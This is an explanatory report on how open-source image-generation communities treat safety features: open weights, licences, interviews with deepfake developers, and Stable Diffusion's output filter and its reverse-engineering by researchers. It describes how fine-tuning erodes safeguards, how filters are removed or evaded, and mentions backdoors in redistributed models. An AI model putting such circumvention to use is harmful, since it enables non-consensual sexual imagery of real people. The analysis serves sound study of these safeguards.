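# Attitudes toward safety features in open-source generative AI communities

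## What are the safety features, and who can change them?

Open-source generative AI communities are loosely connected programmers, artists, hobbyists and small companies who build and share software that produces images or text on the user's own computer. They exchange code on GitHub, models on Hugging Face and Civitai, and advice on forums such as Reddit. A company such as OpenAI runs its most capable models on its own servers, so it can decide for every customer what the model will refuse and what a filter will block. No one has that control over software that runs on users' own computers. Each person who handles a model on its way to the user can keep its safety features, alter them or leave them out, and so can the user. Here, "safety feature" covers training choices, filter programs, labels on pictures, legal terms, website rules and even the way a file stores data.

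### Weights, fine-tuning, forks and defaults

A generative model is built around a long list of numbers called its weights, or parameters. Training adjusts these numbers over many examples until the model produces passable pictures or sentences. The weights then hold what the model has learned, so *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) treats access to them as the key to repurposing a model. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify.

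People often call such models "open source". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment with over 100 expert contributors, uses that term more strictly, because most developers who publish weights withhold the training code and data, and some attach restrictive licences. The European Open Source AI Index, for instance, found downloadable weights for FLUX.2, a family of image models from the company Black Forest Labs, but no list of training data and no training code. Outsiders can run and change FLUX.2, but they cannot rebuild it or check what it was trained on. Publication is also irreversible, because copies that people have already downloaded keep working after the developer stops offering the file.

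Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of data. DreamBooth, a fine-tuning technique that appeared in September 2022, needed only three to five pictures to teach an image model a new subject (Kamachee, Casper et al., 2025, *Video Deepfake Abuse*). Many hobbyists fine-tune by making a LoRA (low-rank adapter), a small file of adjustments used with the original weights. Civitai reported that its users trained 446,000 LoRAs on the site in 2024.

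A fork is a copy of a software project that others develop independently. Open-source licences allow anyone to make one, so a maintainer who insists on an unpopular filter may lose users to a fork without it. A default is the setting that applies unless the user changes it. Defaults matter even though a programmer can easily change them. Many users lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* similarly argues that optional filters, though anyone can disable them, still guard against accidents and unsophisticated misuse and give other developers something to build into products.

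### One model's route to a home computer

FLUX.2 klein 4B Base is an image model with four billion parameters. It needs about 13 gigabytes of graphics memory, which a good gaming computer has. Black Forest Labs describes the safety work it did before release in *FLUX.2 klein base 4B*, the model card (the page that documents a published model's purpose, data, limits and risks). The company filtered several categories of sexual imagery out of the training data and worked with the Internet Watch Foundation, a nonprofit that combats online abuse, to remove known child sexual abuse material. It then fine-tuned the model in several rounds to suppress particular concepts, so that users could not easily use written prompts or uploaded photographs to produce sexual images of children or of real people who had not consented. Alongside the weights, it published separate filters for inputs and outputs,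 an example of a watermark in the pixels, and links to C2PA, a standard for metadata that records where a picture came from.

Black Forest Labs' *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026) reports that an outside firm, Cinder, tested FLUX.2 models and their competitors with nearly 4,000 prompts. The company's fine-tuning cut vulnerabilities by 77 to 98 percent compared with earlier versions, and the finished models had less than a tenth as many as other popular open-weight models. Black Forest Labs commissioned the tests, which covered the models as released, and concedes that they did not directly measure how well the safeguards survive deliberate modification. That is a large gap for a model whose card recommends it for fine-tuning.

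The laboratory also picks the licence. It released the 4B models under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence, and the larger 9B models under a non-commercial one. It requires users of the 9B models to apply filters or manual review, but only encourages this for the 4B models. The 4B card lists forbidden uses, including harassment and non-consensual intimate imagery, but then states that nothing in the card restricts the licence. The list is therefore not binding under the licence, though the law forbids some of those uses.

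Home users can run a model without the laboratory's own code. Many programs rely on a library of reusable code, often Diffusers for image models, which Hugging Face maintains. The library's maintainers decide which components load and in what order, and therefore whether a filter checks the finished picture. Stability AI released Stable Diffusion in 2022 with such a filter. Black Forest Labs' download page for *FLUX.2-dev*, a larger model in the same family as the 4B model, lists the components that turn text into a picture but no separate filter. A program that loads only those files will have no output filter unless its author adds one.

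Other people write the interface, such as ComfyUI, a popular program in which users connect the steps of image generation on screen. Its maintainers choose what the user sees, what is on by default and whether a filter appears at all. They also tend to support new models early. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3 Image Klein* (2026) announced that the company's newest open-weight model, released on 15 October 2026, had support in both ComfyUI and Diffusers from the first day, and a version that runs on 8 gigabytes of graphics memory. Someone who starts in ComfyUI may never run the laboratory's reference code or any filters in it.

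People who fine-tune a model can change the safeguards inside its weights, which libraries and interfaces don't touch. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reviewed research on defences against deliberate retraining. When outside teams tested those defences, the best held for only several hundred training steps. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points to evidence that common, harmless training data can also erode a model's safety training, so someone who adapts a chatbot to legal drafting may pass on a less guarded model without knowing it. The laboratory itself used fine-tuning to suppress sexual content, and others can use the same method to add protection.

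The next party is the redistributor, who repackages a model, usually in a smaller format that suits home computers. Shrinking a model often involves quantization, which stores each weight with less precision. Casper and colleagues list quantization among the changes that can impair a model's safety. A redistributor can also leave the weights unchanged and remove the access gate. Unsloth's *FLUX.2 dev* is an "ungated mirror" of that larger model, with the original weights and licence terms. Its users skip only the gate on the original page, where they must log in, agree to share their contact information and accept the licence before downloading anything. NVIDIA instead added a guardrail of its own, which is covered by the terms of its *flux.2-klein-4b*, a 4B model offered through NVIDIA's trial service.

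Original, fine-tuned and repackaged models all pass through hosting platforms, which can restrict access to a model, label it or delete it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* considers deletion a significant barrier to casual misusers, but a determined person can look for a copy elsewhere. Kamachee and colleagues found a website that archives models and content from Civitai to evade moderation.

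The user makes the final decision about safety features. On a home computer, the user can switch off a filter, skip the watermark or ignore the licence, or install a stricter filter than the laboratory supplied. The laboratory has few ways to find out what a user has done. According to the model card that Unsloth reproduces, Black Forest Labs may approach known deployers of FLUX.2 dev at random to verify that they use filters or manual review, but a private person at home is hardly a known deployer. The laboratory also cannot repair a copy it has already released. Tse and colleagues observe that a fix works only if developers further down the chain choose to adopt it.

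### Where each feature sits

The work needed to remove a safety feature depends largely on where the feature sits. The UK AI Security Institute distinguishes safeguards inside the model from accompanying software and from procedures such as audits and staged release. A user can delete a filter program without training the model, but changing the model's weights takes data, computing time and some skill. Fine-tuners often share their results, so others can download the modified model without repeating the work.

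| Feature | Where it sits | Who can alter or drop it after release | Whom it mainly protects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | In the weights, as things the model never learned | Fine-tuners who supply the missing material | Third parties |
| Refusal training | In the weights | Fine-tuners, sometimes by accident | Third parties, at times the user |
| Output filter | In a separate program | Library and interface maintainers, users | Third parties, and users who do not want to see such material |
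| Watermark or metadata | Usually in the code that runs the model, sometimes in the weights | Maintainers and users; fine-tuners if it is in the weights | People who come across the output |
| Licence terms | In a legal document | Only the rights holder can change them; anyone can ignore them | Third parties and the licensor |
| Model card | On the download page | Fine-tuners and redistributors, who write their own | Mostly the user |
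| Platform rules | On the hosting site | The platform; uploaders can go elsewhere | Both |
| Safe file format | In the file itself | Whoever saves or repackages the model | The user |

Data filtering means removing material from the training data so that the model never learns to produce it. For *MONET* (2026), an open dataset of captioned images, the team first dropped 1.29 million images that an earlier safety revision had flagged. They then ran several detectors for sexual content and removed another 1.19 million images that at least one detector flagged, leaving 118.6 million. They accepted that this rule would discard some harmless pictures. In work on language models by the UK AI Security Institute with EleutherAI and the University of Oxford, filtering resisted malicious fine-tuning more than ten times as effectively as defences added after training. But Casper and colleagues conclude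 that filtering builds durable safeguards when it removes whole fields of science or engineering, and does much less against simpler tendencies such as toxicity.

Refusal training teaches a model to decline certain requests. A chatbot declines in words. The rough equivalent for an image model is to ignore the prompt, crop the picture or obscure part of it, and Cinder's labellers recorded whether a FLUX.2 model had done any of these. An output filter is a separate program that checks what a model has produced and can block or flag it.

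A watermark can be added by the software during generation or trained into the model's weights. The first kind works only if whoever runs the software leaves it in place. *OpenMarkX* (2025) explains that the owner of a language model who wants to recognise its output after release therefore has to train the watermark into the weights. Fine-tuning or editing the weights can still remove it, according to Tse and colleagues.

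Licences, model cards and platform rules are effective only as far as people comply or somebody enforces them. Standard open-source licences cannot forbid particular uses, so some developers write their own. A safe file format such as safetensors, which FLUX.2 uses, works more mechanically, by storing the model's numbers without any code that could run when the user opens the file.

Companies that offer both downloads and a hosted service tend to use different safety features for each. Stability AI's *Stable Safety* lists filters on prompts and outputs, and labels on AI-made content, for its hosted services. For openly released models, it lists filtered training data and, for the most capable ones, a licence that prohibits unlawful or exploitative use. The division reflects what Stability AI can still control after someone downloads a model.

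### Who gets the protection

Some of these features protect the person who runs the software. A safe file format blocks one way a malicious file could take over that person's computer. Someone who handles a model before it reaches that person could also plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers. Casper and colleagues think this is more likely when a model passes through many hands, which also makes it harder to say who is accountable. A model card stating that a model cannot provide factual information helps readers avoid relying on it for facts.

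Other features protect third parties who never chose to use the software, most clearly people whom strangers depict in sexual images without their consent. According to Kamachee and colleagues, early misuse of Stable Diffusion centred on celebrities, and tools such as DreamBooth then extended it to anyone with a few photographs online. The vast majority of the images depict women and girls. The CyberTipline, the American hotline for child sexual exploitation, received 4,700 reports involving generative AI in 2023 and 67,000 in 2024, though these counts also include matters such as grooming guides. The people depicted take no part in developing, distributing or using the software, so they do not file issues on GitHub or vote on defaults, and they may never learn which program made the images.

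Several features protect both the user and other people. A filter on a family computer, for example, spares a child an unpleasant picture and also prevents some pictures of other people. A filter may also protect a business that uses it. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX Non-Commercial License v2.1* requires a licensee to cover the company's losses from claims that arise out of the licensee's failure to apply the required filters. An identifiable operator with money has more reason to take that seriously than an anonymous hobbyist does.

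Self-interest would probably lead people to keep the features that protect themselves and drop the ones that protect strangers, which block pictures and reduce flexibility for the user while somebody else benefits. But the two groups of features also differ in other ways. A safe file format almost never gets in the user's way, whereas a filter makes mistakes that the user sees, and refusal training takes a decision out of the user's hands. People might therefore reject filters because the filters are inaccurate, or because they resent the loss of control, whatever they think of the person in the picture. Examples of communities limiting themselves for the sake of strangers, and of developers rejecting a protection for their own machines because it is a nuisance, would help to tell these explanations apart.

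## How do developers explain their responsibility for misuse?

Developers seldom write down why they left a safeguard out of their software, so the best evidence comes from interviews. Widder, Nafus and colleagues (2022), in *Limits and Possibilities for “Ethical AI” in Open Source*, interviewed members of an open-source project for making deepfakes, videos that replace one person's face with another's. They cite a 2019 study which found that 96 percent of deepfakes online were non-consensual pornography, nearly all of it depicting famous women. The project's developers therefore had a clear reason to think about people outside their own community.

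### One face-swapping project

The project grew out of code that an anonymous user posted to a deepfake forum that Reddit has since banned. The project's first leader copied the code to GitHub, and later leaders rewrote it and chose a free-software licence. The project had no corporate backing. More than 500 people were often online at once in its Discord server, where they asked for technical help and showed each other their videos.

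Widder and colleagues chose this project because its leaders had taken a public stand on ethics and were unusually willing to discuss it. Widder asked the leaders for permission to recruit and worked out the invitation with them, and a leader posted it in the chat server. Eleven people completed interviews, two of them by text chat. All were men, mostly from the United States and Europe, and the most common age group was 35 to 44. Their median experience was seven years in programming and two years with the project. Some wrote or tested code, some moderated or helped users, and some only used the software, as hobbyists or professionals.

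The paper warns that open-source communities differ too much in organisation and politics for anyone to generalise from this one, and that interviews are a limited guide to how people behave. The choice of project probably adds another bias. Volunteers from a community known for its ethical stand, answering an invitation its leaders helped to write, are likely to be more scrupulous than deepfake developers in general, or at least more used to talking about scruples. The paper also appeared two months before the release of Stable Diffusion, and so before hobbyist communities grew around it. Eleven interviews from that time can show which arguments developers use and how well they fit together, but not how common they are.

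### Freedom 0 and the licence

Many participants felt bound by Freedom 0, the free-software principle that anyone may run a program for any purpose. The project's licence, the GNU General Public License (GPL), gives every user that right and requires anyone who publishes a modified version to pass it on. "There are no restrictions on it," one leader said. "And we can't do anything about that." Another participant thought the choice was permanent: "There is no takesies-backsies." A moderator said that giving up open source would "kill the project", which relied on free help and ideas from outsiders.

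The free-software movement refuses to restrict even obviously evil uses of software, for reasons Widder sets out in Stack Overflow's *Can you stop your open-source project from being used for evil?*. The Free Software Foundation opposes licence terms that forbid the use of software in torture because it thinks nobody could enforce them. It also expects that once one developer bans torture, others will ban war or meat production, until nobody can combine programs without breaking some term and users go back to proprietary software. The Open Source Initiative, which decides what counts as an open-source licence, accepts that "giving everyone freedom means giving evil people freedom, too."

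These are serious arguments for keeping use restrictions out of licences, but they don't show that the project was powerless. Widder and colleagues agree that the leaders could no longer change the licence in practice, because they would have needed the consent of many anonymous contributors. But the leader who lamented his lack of control had helped choose the GPL, which he didn't mention when he explained his position. GitHub's licence picker makes this choice easy to overlook, because it points only to licences that protect Freedom 0. The leaders could also do more under the GPL than they claimed. A project can include a filter and leave it on by default, even though the GPL lets other people remove it.

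Coraline Ada Ehmke, who wrote an early licence with ethical restrictions and runs the Organization for Ethical Source, has a more basic objection to Freedom 0. On the podcast Dead Code, Ehmke traces this freedom to Richard Stallman's annoyance at a printer whose software he could not modify. Ehmke argues that it serves people who write software and ignores "collateral users", the people who have software used on them without their consent. For example, a woman whose face appears in a fake pornographic video does not benefit from her right to run the program that made it.

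Ehmke's remedy, a licence that forbids harmful uses, would have done little for her either, because an anonymous abuser is unlikely to read the terms and is hard to sue. Ehmke told Widder that misuse by companies was perhaps the more pressing concern, since companies and their lawyers care what a licence says. The Free Software Foundation was probably right about enforcement for this project, but the leaders were wrong to treat the licence as the limit of what they could do.

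### Would a filter survive?

The leaders had discussed a filter that would recognise pornographic images and stop the software from processing them, and a visible or hidden watermark to mark each video as fake. They decided against such restrictions. Many participants saw "no point", because anyone could read the code and "just rip it out again". Others objected on principle that forced restrictions would "actively invade our user systems". None of the objections in the paper concerns harmless pictures blocked by mistake, though one might expect that complaint from people who work with image software every day.

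One leader thought a filter could do harm because users would copy the code, remove the limits and move to the fork, which would have no ethical guidelines and no moderators. He said that by adding a filter, "you're kind of shooting yourself in the foot". Another participant recalled that when GitHub took down a project popular with music pirates, copies of its code spread widely.

A third participant disagreed, saying that people who want to make abusive pornography aren't interested in how the software works and "just want the end result". He thought restrictions would "stop a lot of people already", though not the "very good programmers" who could remove them. Widder defends this view on the Open Source Initiative's podcast *Deep Dive AI*, calling a filter "a speed bump" and arguing that preventing even a tenth of harmful uses would matter a great deal to the women spared.

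A filter will stop someone who cannot edit code, but only until a skilled programmer publishes an unfiltered version. After that, the unskilled abuser only has to find that version online. How much a filter achieves therefore depends on how easily people can find and install the unfiltered version and whether anyone keeps it up to date. The project never tried a filter, so neither side had evidence, and Widder and colleagues recommend that researchers study how durable such restrictions are. The maintainers of later image generators and face-swapping tools did ship filters, and their experience, covered in the next section, is a better test of the leader's prediction.

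### Somebody else would build it

Many participants believed that deepfake technology would keep improving regardless of what they did. "There's nothing that can be done to stop the steam engine that is progress," one said. Another compared it to a genie out of its bottle. One leader thought that someone had probably used the project to try to influence an election, but said they would have used another app without it. He also reasoned that the technology would have come about whether or not he took part. Participants used this reasoning against legislation too, because "if you ban something, it just goes underground".

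Ehmke answers the argument that someone else would do the work anyway with a story about a locksmith who takes a suspicious job from a stranger because the next locksmith would. By that reasoning, he need only behave as well as the least ethical locksmith he can imagine. Widder gives a more practical reply, that open-source projects are usually short of labour, so a volunteer who works on something else slows a project down, even if the technology eventually gets to the same place.

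The participants had good evidence for part of their case. The original code had spread widely, competing programs existed, and the GitHub page of one of them linked directly to a pornography site. Closing the more scrupulous project might well have sent some of its users to a less scrupulous one. Ehmke's story leaves out this possibility because the next locksmith in it is no worse than the first.

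The argument supports keeping the project open under decent management, but it doesn't cover each improvement to the software. The leaders were working to make the program easier to use and its results more realistic. One described his aim as making an "impenetrable area of computer science" as accessible as possible. Participants took pride in making the methods of film studios available to ordinary people. If their work had widened access for artists, it must have widened access for abusers too, so they could hardly say it made no difference.

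### The neutral tool

"If I painted something offensive, you can't blame the paint manufacturer," one participant said. Others compared the project to Photoshop, which people have long used to put one person's head on another's body. One of them conceded that face-swapping software was more powerful and could do more harm, but he still left its use to "the individual conscience of the user".

Ehmke associates this view with Noam Chomsky's remark that people can use technology, like a hammer, to build a house or to torture someone. In RedMonk's *Science Fiction, the Hacker Ethic, & We Just Build Hammers* (2025), Ehmke calls the idea a "moral firewall" and argues that Chomsky had very general technologies in mind, such as the internet, whereas most software is designed for a specific job. Widder and colleagues draw on the philosopher Bruno Latour, who held that an object's design invites some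 uses and makes others harder. Widder gives the example of a gun, which a person can throw like a frisbee but which is poorly suited to that use.

A face-swapping program is more specialised than paint but less specialised than a weapon. People use it for satire, art and film effects, so the software plainly had legitimate uses. The 96 percent figure covers videos published online and doesn't measure what this project's users made, since many of them may have kept their jokes and experiments private. But the comparison with paint is inadequate because the project could have changed its software to make some videos harder to produce, while a manufacturer can't make paint that resists offensive pictures.

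A minor contributor speculated that the leaders kept the program difficult to use on purpose, to weed out people with bad intentions. Other participants thought the cost of good hardware would keep convincing fakes rare. Both ideas imply that design and price affect who misuses a tool, which conflicts with the view that only the user's conscience matters. Difficulty and cost were also poor safeguards, because a skilled person can lack scruples, hardware gets cheaper, and the leaders were trying to make the program easier to use.

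### More deepfakes as a remedy

Some participants went further and argued that spreading deepfakes would protect the public. A leader called this inoculation, "teaching people not to just blindly believe what they see". Another participant argued that if only a few rich specialists could use Photoshop, ordinary people would have seen few doctored photographs and would be more easily fooled by one.

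The argument has some force for political forgery, where the harm depends on viewers believing the video, but much less for pornography. The anxiety, illness and lost jobs that Widder and colleagues mention don't all depend on anyone believing the video is real, and a victim's coworkers may share it even if they know it is fake. The inoculation also has side effects. One participant feared a time when everyone could make a deepfake on a phone and "video evidence would never be trustable anymore", which would help anyone wanting to dismiss a genuine recording.

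A related defence was that the fakes were too poor to fool anybody. One leader, who was working with his colleagues to improve deepfake quality, wished that people would label their deepfakes, but thought viewers could already tell the videos were fake because "Deepfake quality is not really there".

### Refusing to help

The leaders acted against misuse without changing the software itself. They posted a statement on the project's GitHub page in which they explained the benefits of releasing the program, such as satire, art and learning about AI, and declined to support non-consensual, illegal or unethical uses. A notice in the chat server warned that anyone who even discussed sexual content would be banned immediately. The leaders also refused technical help to people who wanted to make pornographic deepfakes. One said, "Best we can do is say, we refuse to support you."

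A leader explained the blanket rule by saying that he could not tell whether someone asking for help had footage of a consenting wife or of a neighbour's twelve-year-old daughter, and that he wasn't going to spend time finding out. He said he had no objection to pornography itself. Most of the participants who spoke about right and wrong also appealed to consent, or to whether they would show the result to their mothers. One disagreed with the project's rule and thought that making pornography of someone without consent was acceptable as long as nobody else saw it.

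Refusing support is compatible with Freedom 0, because the right to run a program does not include a right to other people's time. Refusal may also be harder to get around than a filter. One person can remove a filter from the code and share the result with everyone, but replacing a helpful forum requires people willing to keep answering the same questions. The leaders were relying on the fact that many would-be abusers needed help, which is also the reason their colleague gave for expecting technical restrictions to work.

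The method was limited because competent users don't need to ask for help and others can lie about why they want it. The same leader admitted that people with such purposes would keep quiet about them. Widder and colleagues write of "clear effects", but their evidence is that the participants took the norms seriously and that leaders had banned people. They didn't measure whether users of the software produced less abusive material.

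One leader did have evidence about what people were making. Crash reports from the program sometimes showed that the user had been working on pornography. "I try not to read what those are," he said. He acknowledged that one could argue for banning these users, but the reports helped him fix bugs, and he wanted to make the software better. Banning them might not have achieved much, since they could have gone on using the program. Still, his choice weakens the claim that the project did everything within its power, because he could have declined to use their crash reports to improve the program for them.

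The leaders' motives were mixed as well. Before they adopted some of these measures, Google had removed the project from its search results, GitHub had put the code behind a login wall, Discord had banned some members, and news coverage had linked the project with non-consensual pornography. One leader said the public statements were a response to the delisting and the blocking. He also worked with GitHub to remove pornographic images from old discussion threads and adopted a code of conduct, which GitHub required before removing the wall. He thought this treatment was unfair because the rival that linked to a pornography site had apparently faced no such restrictions.

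Another leader said the statement came from a spontaneous agreement among people who "just all happened to be in the same place". Both accounts may be true, since the leaders could have disliked abusive uses all along and still needed pressure before they wrote rules and cleaned up the project's pages. When Widder asked one leader how he would feel if someone used the software for something he disagreed with, he said he would not feel "particularly bad", but that it would bother him if the result went viral with the project's name attached. Concern for reputation gave him much more reason to discourage visible misuse than to look for misuse that nobody would connect with the project.

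### Use harm and implementation harm

Widder and colleagues think open source deals well with some harms and badly with others, and they place harms on a continuum. Implementation harm, at one end, comes from faults in a system's code or data, while use harm, at the other, comes from what people do with software that works as intended. One way to place a harm is to ask whether improving the program would remove it. Widder's example of implementation harm is a program that predicts whether a defendant will commit another crime and is biased because of its training data. Better data or code could reduce that bias. Fixing bugs in a program that puts a woman's face into a pornographic film would not remove the harm, because the program causes it by working as intended.

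Open code helps with implementation harm because outsiders can inspect it, propose corrections and see who wrote each line. One participant described a closed-source deepfake app whose author had hidden a program in it that used other people's computers to earn cryptocurrency. Such a program is hard to detect when the code is closed. However, Day (2023), summarising a discussion between Widder and the Data Ethics Club, notes that inspection assumes many people are looking, which is often untrue of small projects. A trained model is also harder to inspect than ordinary code.

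Openness does not help in the same way with use harm. GitHub can show who added a feature, but no public record shows who ran the program or whose photographs they used. The free-software licences that let a reviewer study the code also let everyone else run, copy and modify it, so an abuser can learn the techniques and avoid building a program from scratch.

A company that knows its customers can stop supplying them. After protests by its employees, Google decided not to renew a contract to supply the US military with AI that could improve the targeting of drone strikes. The decision was politically difficult, but legally Google only had to let the contract lapse. Widder also compares the deepfake project with a NASA team he studied. The developers and users of NASA's software agreed that losing a spacecraft would be a disaster, whereas deepfake developers have no such agreement with the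 anonymous users who want to make pornography.

Widder and colleagues call this a continuum because design affects use. A filter, a watermark or a complicated installation is part of the implementation, and each can make harmful use less likely. The distinction is also different from the one between protecting the user and protecting strangers. The biased prediction program harms a defendant who never used it, yet an open-source community would readily accept a correction to its code. This suggests that developers who neglect use harm aren't always indifferent to strangers. They have established methods for fixing faulty software, but participants in this project treated misuse of working software as someone else's decision.

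### Later interviews

Some of the same reasoning appears outside deepfakes, and engineers in companies evidently disclaim responsibility without relying on Freedom 0. Widder and Nafus (2022) interviewed 27 AI engineers in industry, open source and universities for *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*. Many of them regarded the questions in guidelines for responsible AI as outside their power, their competence or their job. Engineers build systems from parts that other people made and pass them on to customers they may never meet, so each can place the problem earlier or later in the chain. In a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Widder compares this with Nike's early refusal to take responsibility for its subcontractors' sweatshops.

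The closest later parallel is *Navigating Uncertainties* (2026), for which Tang, Li and colleagues interviewed 17 developers about how they document generative models on Hugging Face and GitHub. One, who fine-tunes language models for storytelling, wanted a broad licence in the style of the MIT License, under which the owner takes no responsibility for what others do. "I don't have any control over who is abusing it," he said. Another said his team pasted a disclaimer into every model card so that people would know the team was not liable: "we just provide the files". A third saw no need to report a model's biases when the training data was public, since anyone could look at it. Ehmke had already criticised a similar claim by the deepfake developers, that openness alone fulfils a developer's duty.

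Several of Tang and colleagues' participants also argued that a general-purpose language model has so many possible uses that they could not list the bad ones, and one called any attempt a "speculative guess". The developers of the face-swapping project could not have argued this, because they knew exactly what the main abuse was. The range of uses is a fair reason for leaving gaps in a list of risks, but not for having no list, since harassment and impersonation are easy to foresee.

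Some developers did much more. One participant's model card ruled out uses including harassment, impersonation without consent and surveillance. Another participant's team removed training data whose owners had opted out, and tested the model by trying to make it produce offensive content, with help from an ethics team at the same organisation. He said most people thought the resulting section on bias and limitations was good but "don't find it necessary". Not all hobbyists disclaim responsibility either. Kang, Lin and Hwang (2026) interviewed 19 image-model creators for *Policy or Community?*. The creators generally supported rules against explicit harms but were unsure how to divide responsibility with the developers of the original models.

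Tang and colleagues point out that their participants had volunteered for a study of documentation and so may care about it more than most developers do. If so, other developers probably paste in disclaimers more often than this group did and write careful lists of misuse less often.

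## How have maintainers of image tools handled content filters?

The leaders of the face-swapping project predicted that adding a filter would drive users to an unfiltered fork, but they never tried adding one. Stable Diffusion came with an output filter, so everyone who built software around the model had to decide whether to keep it. Their code changes, changelogs and issue trackers (public pages where users report bugs and request features) record their decisions and some of their reasons.

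### Seventeen hidden concepts

The filter relied on CLIP, a model from OpenAI that turns pictures and captions into lists of numbers called embeddings. A picture and a caption that fits it get similar embeddings. The filter's developers chose 17 descriptions of content they wanted to block and stored an embedding for each. They did not document how it worked, so Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022), in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, worked out the procedure from the code:

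1. Stable Diffusion makes a picture from the user's prompt.
2. CLIP turns the finished picture into an embedding.
3. The filter calculates the cosine similarity between this embedding and each of the 17 stored ones. Cosine similarity measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction, with a maximum of 1.
4. If any of the 17 similarities exceeds the threshold for its concept, the user gets a black square instead of the picture.

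The filter blocks a picture with embedding *x* if cos(*x*, *c*) > *t* for at least one concept *c* with threshold *t*. If the picture is close to one of three additional "special care" embeddings, all 17 thresholds drop, which makes the filter stricter. Boykis's *Some notes on the Stable Diffusion safety filter* reproduces code in which they drop by 0.01. People set these thresholds by hand, and according to a comment in the code, a stronger filter will also block more harmless images.

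The developers published the embeddings but not the words behind them. They told Rando and colleagues that they wanted to spare users from reading explicit terms. The contributor natolambert added documentation to the model's page, in *Add safety module functionality to readme*, that gave a different reason, which was that secrecy would make the filter harder to reverse-engineer. One commenter there asked for at least broad hints about what the filter blocked, because some people wanted to be sure it blocked certain things and others wanted to know if it blocked too much.

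Rando and colleagues soon recovered 15 of the 17 secret concepts exactly and found near-perfect matches for the other two. They later learned that a repository belonging to LAION, the group behind the training data, already contained a plain list of the concepts, with no explanation of what it was for.

All 17 of the filter's concepts were sexual, and the three special ones described children. The filter therefore did not screen for violence and gore, including violent pictures of children, or for realistic pictures of real people. It was also unreliable at blocking sexual content, and for one sexual request about half of the explicit pictures got through. Because it blocked nudity, it could stop some fake nudes of real women, but it did not check identity, so it treated them the same as a life drawing of an imaginary model.

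The developers had added the filter only three days before the public release. Rando and colleagues thought removing sexual material from the training data would probably have worked much better than any output filter. They also wanted developers to publish a filter's known weaknesses, so that anyone building an application could decide whether it needed something stronger. The filter's own documentation was little help with that, and in a copy of CompVis' *Model Card for stable-diffusion-safety-checker*, the entries for the developer and the licence both read "More information needed".

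### Black squares

Users of Stable Diffusion complained almost entirely about harmless pictures blocked by mistake, a problem the interviewed face-swappers had not complained about. Boykis got a black square while trying to make a picture of dolphins for a blog post. In *Weird behavior with StableDiffusionSafetyChecker*, a student on a programming course described training the model on photographs of a toy cat. When the student changed the prompt from the toy riding a bicycle to the toy flying a plane, the filter blocked one of the results.

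In *Very strict NSFW censor*, Kelmeilia tested a model by asking for a picture of an astronaut on horseback on Mars and received a black image. (NSFW, or "not safe for work", usually refers to sexual or otherwise explicit material.) After reading an older thread, Kelmeilia suspected that a graphics card fault had produced a plain green picture, which the filter then misclassified as explicit.

The black square kept the students and hobbyists in these cases from seeing what had gone wrong. Kelmeilia and the owner of the toy cat both switched the filter off, though neither was trying to make anything explicit. The thread *The NSFW filter is problematic* shows the same frustration with a public demonstration, whose filter nobody in the thread identified. The user MoonlightRose asked the model to leave out sexual content but still got warnings, and a picture of a man in armour also set off the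 filter. MoonlightRose wanted the operators to remove the filter or make the model obey the request.

These are individual complaints, and people don't usually post when a filter correctly leaves a picture alone. When Rando and colleagues asked for a photograph of Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit, the filter blocked 8 of 15 attempts. It blocked none when they replaced Trump with Joe Biden, Penélope Cruz, "a man" or "a woman". CLIP apparently placed pictures of Trump close to the concept "NSFW". They had found this prompt by chance, so the result shows an odd bias but doesn't measure the overall error rate. In *Safe Latent Diffusion*, Schramowski (2023) used different classifiers to measure inappropriate images because the built-in one had a high rate of false alarms.

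Even when a filter is fairly accurate, most of the images it replaces with black squares can be harmless. Suppose, as a made-up example, that a user generates 1,000 images and 10 are explicit. The filter blocks 9 of these and wrongly blocks 5 percent of the other 990, or about 50. The user then sees about 59 black squares, and about 85 percent of them are mistakes, even though the filter classified about 95 percent of all the images correctly and missed only one explicit image.

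The share of blocked images that are mistakes depends on what the user makes. If 300 of the 1,000 images were explicit, the same filter would catch 270 and wrongly block 35, so only about 11 percent of the blocked images would be mistakes. Users who are least interested in explicit images therefore have the most reason to think the filter is broken, so irritation with a filter is weak evidence that a user wanted to make something it was meant to block.

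### The Diffusers dispute

Most programmers encountered the filter through Hugging Face's Diffusers library. In October 2022 its maintainer Patrick von Platen made the filter easier to leave out. The library's changelog, as copied by Safety CLI, lists the change as "Give more customizable options for safety checker". A post in the thread *Lesson 9 official topic*, on the fast.ai programming course's forum, welcomed the option for experiments and research. Its writer asked readers not to use the option for "anything facing the public", because doing so might break the model's licence.

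The new option led to another request on GitHub, *Allow safety checker pipeline configuration that returns boolean array*. The person who opened the issue wanted the filter to return a list of yes-or-no answers (a "boolean array") showing which pictures it had flagged as explicit, without blacking them out. Developers could now keep the whole filter or drop it, but many sites let adults choose what they see. Reddit, for instance, covers explicit pictures with a warning that viewers must click through. The proposal would have taken a few lines of code and left blacking out as the default.

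The issue drew 30 comments, 12 of them from maintainers. A Hugging Face ethicist who posts as meg-huggingface agreed that the company should write and maintain better tools for handling generated pictures, including blurring. As far as the ethicist remembered, the black squares had come out of discussions with Stability AI. The ethicist said of the approach that "it definitely wasn't one I had recommended". According to the ethicist, Hugging Face had too few engineers with free time for "the more nuanced work needed here", and was drafting a job description but had not yet approved it. The ethicist invited volunteers to help in the meantime, but wanted Stability AI to agree to any new approach.

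Another commenter asked why Stability AI had a say at all, since it seemed neither to maintain the original code nor to have written the research paper. The question was reasonable, since people at several organisations had worked on the model. Hugging Face maintained the code but felt it needed another company's consent to change how the filter behaved, which helps explain why the filter stayed crude. The person at Hugging Face who thought most about ethics had not wanted this design, and nobody in the exchange defended the black squares as the best way to protect anyone.

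Diffusers normally warned programmers when they loaded a model without the filter. On 24 November 2022, von Platen's *Make sure warning is not displayed for safety checker* turned off this warning for Stable Diffusion 2, whose makers had filtered its training data. Having no output filter became the default for that model.

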